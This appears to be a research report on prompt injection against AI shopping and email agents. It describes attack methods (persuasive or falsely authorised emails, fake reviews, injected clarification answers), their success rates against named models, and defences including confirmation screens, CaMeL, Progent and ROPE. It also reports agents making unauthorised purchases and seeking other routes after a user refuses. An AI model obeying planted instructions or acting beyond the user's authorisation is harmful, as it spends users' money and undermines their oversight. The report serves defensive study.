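An attacker can lie about any of these features, or tell the truth about them and argue that the action would serve the user's interests. In a test of the second approach, a language model wrote emails to persuade an agent to send a reply its user had not authorised. The model was supposed to rely on arguments, such as the harm a delay might cause. The emails rarely worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but worked against GPT-5.2 in 79 per cent of cases. Some of the successful emails broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so the figure overstates how often argument alone works.

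*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* also uses context to decide whether an instruction is an attack. In its main example, the same instruction to delete a file can be routine tidying or an attack, depending on who gave it and what the user wanted. The paper treats whether an instruction came from an authenticated source and whether the action serves the user's task as separate questions. It defines indirect prompt injection as a case where the source is not authenticated and the action does not serve the task.

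The party request is too loose to settle the second question, so the decision depends mostly on who asked. But the partner is not logged in to the agent either, so an agent that applied the source test literally would reject the plates along with the gift card. The agent may buy the plates only if it treats the user's request as the instruction and the partner's email as information about how to carry it out, which is close to Anthropic's position.

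People would still disagree about whether an agent may act on some emails, even if the agent knew every relevant fact. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that reasonable people differ over norms, and that users delegate in casual and ambiguous language. One couple might assume that either of them can order a 60-dollar cake for a party without asking, while another would expect to discuss it first.

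### Four possible rules

A developer has to turn these ideas into rules an agent can apply. The agent could ignore all instructions in email, trust known senders, act only within limits the user set beforehand, or prepare any action but ask the user before committing to it.

The party is one test case. In a second, a thief has taken over the partner's email account and uses it to ask for a 200-dollar gift card for the host. In a third, the user told the agent months ago to reorder printer ink whenever it runs out. The flatmate now emails to say the ink has run out, and a fraudster emails a false notice that a more expensive cartridge has replaced the usual one.

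| Rule | Party | Hijacked partner | Printer ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions in mail | Blocks the plates and the gift card | Blocks the gift card | Blocks the flatmate's request and the false notice |
| Trust known senders | Allows the plates, blocks the gift card | Allows the gift card | Allows the flatmate's request, blocks the notice if its sender is unknown |
| Stay within preset limits | Blocks everything until the user sets limits | Blocks the gift card if the limits exclude it | Allows the usual ink, blocks the dearer cartridge |
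| Prepare, then ask | Both items can reach the cart, and the plates wait for approval | The user may approve the gift card | Every cartridge waits for approval |

**Ignoring instructions in mail** gives the best protection of the four against strangers, but it makes the agent useless for much of what people want. The rule is also hard to define, because a sensible assistant would respond in the same way whether the partner wrote "please buy plates" or just "we have no plates". If the rule covers only direct commands, a stranger can get around it by presenting a request as a fact, but extending it to facts would stop the agent from even using the amount on a bill.

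Training a model to resist instructions in outside text does not reliably teach it to follow this rule either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained this way. In the earlier test with false claims of permission, SecAlign sent an unauthorised reply in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for the ordinary Llama model. The researchers suggest the training may have taught SecAlign to resist the usual patterns of attack rather than to consider what the user had allowed.

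SecAlign did withhold every reply in another test, which used 4,300 planted instructions written by people. But the user had also asked for a warning about suspicious content, and SecAlign flagged only 55 per cent of the planted instructions, while ordinary Llama flagged 90 per cent. An agent that silently ignores a fraudulent email protects the user's money that time, but the user doesn't learn that somebody is trying to steal from them.

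**Trusting known senders** matches how people usually behave, and it gives the right answer in the ordinary party case. But it wrongly blocks a caterer writing for the first time, or the party's host if the user has never exchanged emails with them. It fails completely when a thief controls the partner's account, because the message comes from the partner's real address and checking the address more carefully doesn't help.

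Even honest contacts can exceed their authority, so knowing who wrote an email is not enough to determine what that person may spend. A regular ink supplier, for example, is a known sender but has an interest in selling more ink.

An agent trusts its user most, but an email can contain a false claim about what the user has said. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, an automated attacker revised emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorised it only to read. The original emails got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 0.67 per cent of 150 scenarios. Over three series of up to 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 96.7 per cent. The attack most often worked by convincing the assistant that the user had already given permission.

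The best of these emails also worked without further changes in 63 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 93 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacker had seen the assistant's standing instructions, which a real attacker might not have, and the test involved sending emails rather than buying anything. The results still suggest that an agent should accept the user's permission only through the channel where the user gives it instructions, and never on the evidence of an email.

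OpenAI's policy includes a case much like the hijacked account. A user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company page, but somebody has altered the page to tell readers to switch off a login protection. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that this is odd and ask the user. The same approach would catch a sudden request from a partner for 5,000 dollars in gift cards. The agent might not question a request for a single gift card for a party's host, because that is much less strange.

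**Staying within preset limits** suits the printer ink particularly well. The user can name the cartridge, the shop, the address and a maximum price, so the flatmate's email can only trigger an order the user has already described. The rule wrongly blocks a replacement if the manufacturer has in fact discontinued the old cartridge. It also allows repeated orders if the user sets a limit for each order but none for the month, so false reports of empty cartridges could trigger many unneeded orders.

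For the party, the user has set no limits, so the agent has to propose some. The two then agree on what OpenAI's policy calls a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent confirms the dates, the hotel area, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour window for making the reservations. For the party, the scope might allow food, drink and tableware up to $60 in total, delivered to the user's home by Friday.

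The agent should draft these limits before it opens the mailbox. If it reads the mail first, the stranger's message could influence the limits it proposes, and the user might agree to a 250-dollar budget that includes "gifts" without knowing where the idea came from.

Limits cap a loss but don't always prevent it. If the only limit is 60 dollars in total, the thief in the partner's account can ask for a 50-dollar gift card. Restricting the order to tableware sent to the user's address leaves very little worth stealing, but it also rules out a present for the host, which the user might have been happy to buy. OpenAI accepts this trade-off, telling the assistant to stay within the agreed scope even when going outside it seems to be in the user's interest, and to ask for a wider scope if it needs one.

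OpenAI also requires every scope to have an end time, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. That rules out "reorder ink until further notice". Renewing permission every few months would be a minor inconvenience, and forgotten instructions would eventually lapse.

**Preparing anything and asking before committing** needs the least planning by the user. A user who checks the order carefully can remove the stranger's gift card before paying. But the rule wrongly delays the plates, which could arrive too late for the party if the user is on a long flight and can't approve the order. It can also let through harmful changes made before payment, such as a new delivery address in the account.

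The hijacked account is a hard case for this rule because the user may believe the message too. The approval request might accurately say that an email from the partner's account asked for a gift card. The user could expose the fraud by asking the partner in person, but would have to think of doing so.

Requiring approval for every ink purchase removes most of the benefit of a standing order. OpenAI warns that requiring several confirmations for trivial actions could teach people to approve everything automatically, and Anthropic counts unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault.

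Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *ASPI*, which found that agents became much more susceptible to planted instructions when researchers put them into a state of seeking clarification. The danger is presumably greatest when the agent looks for the answer in outside text, so it should ask the user directly and wait for the user's reply.

The strongest arrangement combines the last two rules. The agent buys without asking within limits the user set before it read the email, and asks about anything else. An email from a known sender can prompt the agent to ask, but cannot widen the limits. With the party limits above, the agent would order the plates, ask the user about the partner's gift card and probably just report the stranger's. The arrangement still fails if a thief asks for something within the limits or persuades the user as well as the agent. It also needs software, rather than the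 model, to enforce the limits, because a model that has misread an email may misread a limit too.

### Does adding to a cart need consent?

The "prepare, then ask" rule depends on preparation being harmless. For a shopping agent, preparation usually means filling a cart, and there are reasonable arguments for and against letting an agent do that without asking.

One argument for letting the agent add items to a cart without asking is that this is free and easy to undo. A filled cart is also a better draft than a written list, because it can show the current price, the delivery charge and whether the goods will arrive by Saturday. If the agent had to ask before adding each packet of napkins, most users would rather do the shopping themselves. OpenAI expects agents to fill in details that the user left out, provided the agents carefully control the real-world effects. A cart that the user reviews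 before paying seems to meet that condition.

A shopping cart belongs to the account and can keep its contents after the agent's task ends. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* uses a cooking assistant as its running example, and treats adding tofu to the cart as a change in the outside world, unlike searching for a recipe. The user may overlook an item the agent added when they next check out, or someone in the household who shares the account may assume that somebody wanted it. If the shop regularly sends out an order of whatever is in the cart, the item will be bought unless someone removes it.

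Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on who has to undo it. OpenAI prefers actions that the assistant can easily undo itself over those that need further work from the user. An agent can easily remove an item it added, but it has no reason to remove the stranger's gift card if it has mistaken it for a party supply, so the user has to find the mistake.

OpenAI's example of tidying a mailbox partly supports both sides. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotions. The assistant offers to show the user a list before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Archiving resembles filling a cart, since it changes the account in a way the user can undo. Showing a list changes nothing in the account, and an agent could just as easily list party supplies in the chat instead of adding them to a cart. However, the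 assistant waits for the user to agree before it archives anything.

The purpose of the user's request seems a better guide than reversibility alone. A user who asks an agent to get what they need for a party has asked it to shop, and can expect some poor suggestions in the cart. But if the user asks for a summary of the morning's email, adding even a $12 pack of plates to the cart would go beyond the request.

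When a user has asked an agent to shop, it can avoid most of the remaining harm by showing which email led to each item and removing anything the user hasn't approved by the end of the task. For example, someone buying party supplies could easily spot a line reading "gift card, 200 dollars, requested by an unknown sender". The agent needs separate consent to use a new delivery address.

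## Does asking the user to confirm prevent it?

Confirmation would catch the stranger's gift card if the agent stopped before ordering it, the approval screen showed it, and the user read the screen. The companies' documents suggest that agents usually stop when nobody is interfering with them. There is much less evidence about what users notice.

### What the products ask

ChatGPT's cloud browser asks the user before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as making a payment. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the question appears in the chat. Permission to visit a website is separate, so a user who has allowed every site should still be asked before a payment. The agent can keep working after the user closes the computer, so the question may arrive hours after the user made the request.

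A shop can also provide commands for ChatGPT to use, which OpenAI calls site tools. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists updating a shopping cart as one use for these tools, and requires the user to confirm purchases. Under the same policy, instructions from a website cannot authorise a sensitive action. The list of sensitive actions does not include cart changes, so ChatGPT could probably add the gift card to the cart without asking the user specifically about it.

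Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of August 2026, prohibits the browser extension from making purchases or completing instructions from emails, whatever the user has permitted. In manual mode, the user approves a plan that names the websites and the approach, and Claude works within it but asks again before steps such as entering sensitive information. In automatic mode, Claude reviews its own actions and asks when needed. A third mode skips all approvals, and nothing checks what Claude does.

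Yet Choi and colleagues used a fake review to make Claude in Chrome place a one-click order. Their test may predate the current wording of the ban, but that wording might not have helped. Claude was trying to open more reviews, so it had no reason to think a rule about purchases applied.

Google's design for Chrome, which Parker described in December 2025, includes a fixed check that compares a site's address with a list and asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site. The examples of such sites do not include ordinary shops. Before a purchase, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to take the last step. In Google's illustration, the agent adds T-shirts to a cart by itself and hands over to the user at the payment page.

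### A rule for the model or a lock in the software

OpenAI puts ChatGPT's confirmation policy in the system message, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, and trains the model to follow it (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI can therefore change the policy quickly.

GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 in OpenAI's tests of confirmation for financial transactions and 0.94 in its general confirmation tests. These scores are encouraging for ordinary use, but the card doesn't give the number of cases or report how well confirmation works during an attack. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4.

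As with spending limits, a misled model may misapply a written rule to ask the user before buying. It can buy the gift card without asking if it misidentifies a purchase button or accepts a false claim in an email that the user has already agreed.

Software can hold an order until the user answers, regardless of whether the model treats the purchase as authorised. But the software has to detect orders, which is fairly easy if the shop has a specific command for placing them and much harder if any button on any page might place one. It must also cover every route to a purchase, including orders placed through a second assistant.

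*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a test for an approval. Someone who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that follows. A "yes" in a chat fails this test if the agent or an outsider can also write in that chat. The researchers examined ten systems for running agents and could measure the link between approval and action in eight. In four of those eight, the action could change after the approval.

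Safeguards can also fail to activate without any attack. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that OpenAI's Operator spent 31 dollars on a dozen eggs in early 2025, a failure that the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler made public. Later that year, OpenAI announced a "watch mode" for Atlas, which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked at another tab. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that Atlas carried on after he switched to another application, though he tested it shortly after the launch and on only two sites, GitHub and an online banking site.

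Even a working watch mode would take a lot of the user's time. Tangermann noted in *OpenAI's New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that a user might have to watch for ten minutes while the agent added three items to an Amazon cart. Most people could add the items themselves in less time.

### What an approval must show

Suppose the agent in the party example puts both items in the cart and asks, "Place order, 212 dollars?" The total is correct, but it combines 12 dollars for plates with 200 dollars for the gift card. A user who expected to spend about that much on the party might well approve. The table shows what the user would need to see instead.

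| Detail | What the screen should show | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Paper plates, 12 dollars; digital gift card, 200 dollars | Nearly all the money is for the gift card |
| Seller | The shop, and any outside seller using it | A fake shop or an unfamiliar seller |
| Total | 212 dollars, with delivery and any repeat charges | An unexpected fee or subscription |
| Delivery | Plates to the user's home; gift card code to an unfamiliar email address | Somebody else will receive the code |
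| Payment method | The card or account the agent will use | The agent has chosen the wrong one |
| Reason for each item | Plates: email from the partner; gift card: email from an unknown sender | A stranger asked for the gift card |

ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen, as described earlier, shows the merchant, items, total and card, so a user who reads the list should notice the gift card. The description doesn't mention the delivery address, which would help the user spot a diverted parcel, or the email that led to each item, which would help them spot a stranger's request.

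Some agents show the user very little when they ask for confirmation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks "Allow this action?" with no context, and concludes that it leaves users "essentially guessing". Even a full description of the order may not be enough, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, a gift card order looks the same whether the user's partner or a stranger suggested it.

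The protection also depends on who writes the description, because a deceived agent may describe the order as "party supplies, 212 dollars". Kodathala and colleagues tested this with an email instead of a purchase. The user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added an outsider as a hidden recipient. The researchers then asked 15 language models to approve or refuse the action. All 15 approved when they read the agent's own description, which left out the hidden recipient, and all 15 refused when they read a description that separate software had generated from the actual email command.

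Across all the tests, descriptions generated by trusted software raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Kodathala and colleagues did not test people, so the results show that the descriptions contained the necessary information, but not that a busy shopper would use it.

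The hardest detail to supply in a confirmation request is why each item is being bought. The shop doesn't have the email, and the model may be wrong about who wrote it, so the software that fetches the mail would have to keep its own record of the sender.

### What people notice

No published study appears to have measured how often shoppers notice that an email has changed what their agent is buying. The closest evidence on approvals comes from other tasks, mostly programming.

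*Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested planted instructions that led agents to do small, plausible things while installing software, such as adding an unnecessary package. Agents could ask a simulated novice user, played by a language model, whether to go ahead. The simulated user said yes to between 54.5 and 83.3 per cent of the questions, depending on the agent and the website. Three real people without expert knowledge answered the same questions and said yes to 68.5, 74.3 and 77.1 per cent.

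Letting the agent ask the user to confirm raised the attacks' success rate in all eight comparisons, by an average of 7.8 percentage points. The largest rise was for GPT-5.1 on one website, from 21.2 to 42.4 per cent. This is probably because, in doubtful cases, the agent would sometimes have refused on its own, but it went ahead once the user said yes.

Three people are far too few to establish a general approval rate. The researchers also chose requests that were hard to recognise as harmful, and counted an attack as successful if the agent showed an intention to carry it out. A 200-dollar gift card is probably easier to question than an unfamiliar software package. Zhang and colleagues expect users to reject conspicuous harms such as transfers of money, but their confirmation test covered only inconspicuous ones.

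In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported checking less carefully over time. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. This is called approval fatigue, and it also makes past approvals a poor guide to what a user wants. An agent that stopped asking because its user always said yes might be relying on approvals the user gave without paying attention.

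People may not notice when their attention lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, which found that users could describe overseeing it less but might not recognise this as it happened. The researchers then observed 36 people working with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly wrong or wrong in ways that were easy to miss. Telling users to check carefully will have limited effect if they don't know when they have stopped checking.

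Some users turn off confirmation prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The agent's actions had been approved automatically in 80 reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some overlap. Without automatic approval, users could face hundreds of prompts in one session. These reports can't be used to estimate how often people approve something harmful, because users rarely report the times when nothing went wrong.

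Earlier research on ordinary software supports this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites findings that few people read or understand permission screens when installing an app, and that people tend to accept dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. It also cites evidence that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so better approval screens could help.

A direct test with shoppers would not be hard to design. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, on interfaces designed to manipulate users. The same study design with planted emails and a simulated shop would show how many people stop an unauthorised gift card purchase.

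### When the agent asks for missing details

Agents also ask questions when a request is incomplete, such as which date or recipient the user meant. As mentioned earlier, Ma and colleagues cite a warning about such questions, but the experiment behind it supports a narrower conclusion.

Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, took tasks from AgentDojo and removed one detail from each so that the agent had to ask for it. They tested ten models on 728 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, covering office work, messaging, travel and banking. In the main comparison, the agent found the planted instruction either in an ordinary tool result while working on a complete request, or in the answer to its question.

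Attacks succeeded far more often when they arrived in the answer. The success rate rose from 1.8 to 34 per cent for OpenAI's o3, from 1.1 to 24.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 11.1 to 63.1 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to zero in both cases.

But the comparison changes both whether the agent is waiting for an answer and how the attack reaches it. When the researchers put the attack in an ordinary tool result in both cases, asking a question had a small, mixed effect. It raised the attack's success rate by 2.3 to 5 percentage points for the Gemini models, made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and lowered the rate for DeepSeek V3.2 and the Qwen3 models. Most of the large increase therefore seems to come from the agent's trust in the answer rather than from asking.

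An attacker would need a way to get text into that answer. In *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, an article for Scale AI, the company behind the study, Siegel (2026) suggests that the text could come from a document the user consults or from a system that passes messages between the user and the agent. In the party example, the agent might ask what else the user needs, and the user might paste in the stranger's "reminder" without reading it closely.

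The study did not test approval of purchases. Its results don't count against asking the user to confirm an order, because a button that accepts only yes or no leaves no room for planted text. They do support keeping that confirmation separate from open questions such as "what should I buy?" Filtering the answers helped only partly. For Gemini 3 Flash, it lowered the attack success rate from 35.7 to 27 per cent, and restricting the agent's tools lowered it to 23.9 per cent.

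### Cart, address or final order?

An agent could ask the user to confirm at several points in an order. The table compares three of them for a weekly shop of 40 items delivered to the usual address.

| When the agent asks | What the user could stop | What could still go wrong | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each addition to the cart | An unwanted item, before it is mixed with the others | A later change of address; careless approval after many harmless items | 40 |
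| At a change of address | A parcel or gift card code going to a stranger | Unwanted goods sent to the user's home | None |
| At the final order | Anything the approval screen shows | A long list can hide one item; a changed address or cart may remain after a refusal | 1 |

Asking about each item lets the user judge one thing at a time and reject the gift card before the agent adds it to the groceries in the cart. It would also protect a user who later checks out without the agent and doesn't read the whole cart.

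The disadvantage is that nearly every question would be about a harmless item. After approving 30 groceries, the user would be in the habit of saying yes. Asking about the gift card again at checkout would add less protection than it seems, because a user who approved it once without thinking will probably do so again.

Too many questions can also lead people to choose a setting that turns them all off. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, found that the only alternative to asking the user was often to have a language model review the actions, and users had little or no control over its decisions. Anthropic's automatic mode includes such a review, but the company still recommends that users supervise the agent closely or consider returning to manual approval when money is involved.

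Limiting the number of approval requests doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kodathala and colleagues built an approval system that limited repeated requests, but a compromised agent that flooded it with requests still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time. The human approver was simulated, so these figures depend on assumptions about how people tire.

It is better for a shopping agent to ask for confirmation only at the steps where the user has most to lose. These are placing the final order, unless it falls within preset limits, and using any new delivery address, including an email address that will receive a gift card code. These requests would be rare enough for the user to notice. A request to confirm the address would have interrupted Zenity's attack on Atlas before the agent reached the purchase button.

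The agent can then add items to the cart without asking about each one, as long as the final screen makes unusual items easy to find. The screen could list gift cards, subscriptions and anything an unknown sender requested above the 40 groceries.

When a user refuses a purchase, the agent should also undo its preparation, including any address it added, and stop trying to buy the item. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission, and that doing so is helpful when a website is down but dangerous when the user has just refused to pay.

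## Which technical limits hold when the model is deceived?

Some defences try to stop the model from mistaking a stranger's emailed instructions for part of the user's request, and they are only as reliable as the model or filter that makes that judgement. Others restrict what the agent can do, so that an unauthorised order fails even if the model is deceived. These restrictions protect the user more reliably, but they also block many purchases that the user wants.

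### Training, reminders and filters

Training methods such as SecAlign teach a model to follow the user and ignore instructions in outside text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after every tool result, and spotlighting puts special markers around outside text. Filters such as PIGuard remove suspicious text before the agent reads it.

All of these run into difficulty because outside text is often supposed to steer the agent. In *AgentDyn*'s simulated shop, a friend emails the user to say a light bulb has failed and ask for a replacement. If the agent ignored the email or a filter removed it, the agent would fail the task.

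*Self-Evolving Defense* describes a newer method in which a language model reviews each finished task. If an attack succeeded, the system writes a rule about what to check next time. It adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions for later tasks. On AgentDyn, this cut the attack success rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash from 33 to 0.5 per cent, and the agent still completed 73.3 per cent of its users' tasks.

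That result is excellent, but it depends on the agent reading the rules and applying them correctly. The attacks in this test were also fixed in advance, so a rule learned from an early case could easily fit later ones. The paper's adaptive attackers tried to get harmful answers out of the model, which is a different problem from planting instructions in a mailbox.

### Separating the reader from the shopper

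A more radical approach prevents the part of the agent that can shop from reading email. Simon Willison proposed a simple version in 2023, the Dual LLM pattern, which Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads outside text but cannot act. Its results are stored in variables that the privileged model can pass on but cannot read.

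Keeping email content from the privileged model works well for summarising mail, because only the user needs to read the summary. The agent shopping for the party needs the requests in the emails, so this approach doesn't work there.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, extends the pattern so that values from outside text can be used under supervision. For "buy the plates my partner wrote about", it would work roughly like this:

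1. A model that has seen only the user's request writes a short program: find the partner's email, extract the product, order one pack.
2. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts the product from the email.
3. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before the order goes out, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy, which might say that the delivery address must come from the user.

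The stranger's email can't add a step to this program, because the program was complete before any email was read. This also makes CaMeL a poor fit for the party request, because the shopping steps can't be written in advance when the need to shop only becomes clear from the email.

Jacob and colleagues loosen the separation slightly. In their method, type-directed privilege separation, the quarantined model can send the privileged model four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote beforehand. None of these can hold a sentence or carry an instruction. They also limit the length of any list of values, since a long enough series of numbers could encode text.

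The test agent shopped in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. An attacker added text to one review of the product the user wanted, to make the agent leave the page and buy something else. In the protected version, a quarantined model read each review and returned two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The shopping model saw only the median scores and the number of reviews.

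With GPT-4o and 500 shopping requests, the defence cut the attack success rate from 31.7 per cent to zero. The agent fully met 21.8 per cent of requests without the defence and 22.4 per cent with it, so the defence did not measurably reduce performance, although performance was low in both cases.

The figure of zero applies only to instructions in reviews. The shopping model still read the rest of the product page, including the description, so a dishonest seller could plant an instruction there. The method also doesn't stop false information. Jacob and colleagues accept that someone who posts 20 glowing reviews of bad plates will raise the median score without giving any instructions.

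They also tested an agent that arranges meetings by email, which is closer to the party example. The quarantined model turned each reply into a list of time slots. Under attack, the agent leaked the user's calendar in 63 per cent of email exchanges without protection and in none with it. When nobody was attacking, it arranged 91 per cent of meetings successfully with protection, compared with 90 per cent without. The defence lowered the success rate of a third agent, which fixed software bugs, from 68.3 to 45 per cent, probably because a bug report loses a lot of information when reduced to numbers and categories.

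Party shopping falls between the calendar and the bug reports, because the permitted types can easily hold a request like "Tableware, one pack" but not one like "The blue ones we had at Anna's birthday".

### Allowing only listed sites or tools

The restriction users are most likely to encounter is site permission. ChatGPT, Claude in Chrome and Google's agent all ask, in some cases, for permission to visit a website. This helps when a task needs only one site, because an agent that can open only the mailbox can't order a gift card from a shop's website. But the party request needs both the mailbox and the shop, and once the user has allowed both, site permissions don't stop the agent from buying gift cards as well as plates.

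A user can make these controls more effective by splitting the job into two tasks. In the first, the agent can read email but can't open the shop, and it writes a shopping list. The user reads the list and deletes anything a stranger's email added, such as a gift card. In the second, the agent can open the shop but not the mailbox. The second task should be a new conversation, because an agent's history can carry the stranger's text from one site to the next. This takes a few minutes and requires no new technology.

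Keeping the agent logged out of the shop prevents it from using the cards saved there. OpenAI recommended this for Atlas whenever a task didn't need an account. However, an agent that can read the user's mail could sign in to the shops that accept an emailed code, and an agent with its own wallet may not need a saved card.

Developers can restrict tools as well as sites. A tool is a single command, such as "search mail" or "check out". The simplest method, Tool Filter, selects the tools that seem relevant to the user's request and removes the rest before the agent starts. For the party, it might remove the checkout tool, because the user never mentioned buying. If the filter kept that tool, the agent could buy either item.

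*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also controls the details of each command. Its policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments (the values that go with a command). A rule might allow a Slack message, but only to Alice. Software compares every command with the rules and blocks anything that no rule allows.

A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A program called a solver then checks whether each change would allow any command that the current policy doesn't. If it would, someone has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

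In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's email. At first the agent may only search for that email, which contains a request to post a summary of recent mail on Slack. The model proposes letting the agent read mail and post on Slack, and an approver accepts. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows automatically so that the agent can post only to that user. When another email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent needs a new permission to do so, which the approver can refuse.

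On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1 per cent, and only 6 per cent of policy changes needed approval. But if the user approves "check out" without naming a product, buying the gift card needs no further permission. Developers can also set Progent to approve every extension of the policy automatically, which would remove most of the protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in tool results could cause the update mechanism to relax its rules, and that Progent's guarantees depend on someone writing correct and complete policies.

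DRIFT plans the expected steps and values from the user's request, then has a language model judge whether departures from the plan are acceptable. This is more flexible than CaMeL, but a planted instruction may cause the judge to approve a harmful departure. DRIFT can also be too strict. In one test, the user asked the agent to summarise a document from Lily and email the summary back to her. DRIFT guessed Lily's address before the agent had read her email, then blocked the agent from using the real one.

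### Tracing where a value came from

ROPE, short for Routed Origin Policy Enforcement, checks the source of each important value instead of predicting the agent's steps. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, divide the work as follows:

1. **Setup.** For each set of tools, a model lists every command that changes something and every sensitive field in it, such as a payment recipient or a product number. It gives each field a default rule about where the value may come from. People review the list once.
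2. **Routing.** For each task, a model called the router reads the user's request and trusted account details, but no outside text. It notes which sources the user named and adjusts the rules if necessary.
3. **Labelling.** As the agent works, software labels what it reads by origin, using facts from the platform such as an email's verified sender. It ignores any claim that the text makes about its own origin.
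4. **Checking.** Before a command changes anything, software compares the value in each sensitive field with the sources that its rule accepts. If one value fails, the whole command fails.

For most fields, ROPE accepts values from up to three places: the user's request, a verified source that the user named, and the user's own records, such as past orders. The command runs only if *x*ₚ ∈ *A*ₜ(*r*ₚ) for every sensitive field *p*, where *x*ₚ is the value in the field and *A*ₜ(*r*ₚ) is the set of values that the field's rule *r*ₚ accepts at step *t*. The rules stay fixed during a task, but the set of accepted values can grow as the agent reads more trusted text. A value must also appear whole in that text, so an email that mentions 120 does not allow the value 12.

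ROPE's final check doesn't use a language model, so rewording an email doesn't change the check's answer for a given value. ROPE's results therefore barely changed in tests with adaptive attacks, while the attack success rate against DRIFT quadrupled on one model.

In the researchers' simulated shop, a new delivery address must appear in the user's request. The recipient of a bank transfer must come from the request or a named source. At checkout, product numbers must come from the request or the user's records. No rule covers adding an item to the cart, so a deceived agent could add a gift card, which the user might later buy by accident.

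ROPE would probably handle the party badly with these settings. "Go through my mail" doesn't name a sender, so the partner's and the stranger's emails both count as untrusted, and both purchases fail at checkout. If the user names the partner, the router can accept values from the partner's email. But if that email contains the words "paper plates" and not the shop's product number, the check may still refuse the order.

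The exception is when the user has bought the same plates before, because their product number is then in the order history and the purchase can go ahead. A stranger's email could also lead the agent to reorder a gift card the user once bought for a nephew, because ROPE checks where a value came from, not whether the user wants to use it now. A second rule restricting who may receive the gift card code would prevent most of that harm.

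Ma and colleagues analysed all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their main tests. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and involved no command. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive detail to be filled in entirely from text an attacker could write.

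ROPE also blocks some legitimate tasks. Across 411 runs without an attack, the agents failed 215 tasks, and ROPE had refused at least one command in 96 of those. In 83 of the 96, the correct value appeared only in text that anyone could have written. In one, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill and said that the payment instructions were in the bill. ROPE refused because the account number appeared nowhere else. This caution was reasonable because a thief could have altered the number, but it left the bill unpaid.

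The protection also depends on how good the router is. For an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3 Flash as the router raised the number of rules loosened over 60 tasks from two to 67 and the attack success rate from 0.3 to 5.8 per cent. Forbidding routers to loosen any rule reduced the rate to zero for all of them, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed at most 18.3 per cent of its tasks, compared with 36.7 per cent when Opus could adjust the rules.

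### What the limits cost

Progent appeared to barely reduce agents' task performance on AgentDojo. *AgentDyn*, a harder set of tests from February 2026, suggests that this was partly because AgentDojo's tasks are easy to plan. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. Outside text in AgentDojo also rarely contains helpful instructions, so a defence can block all instructions in that text and still score well.

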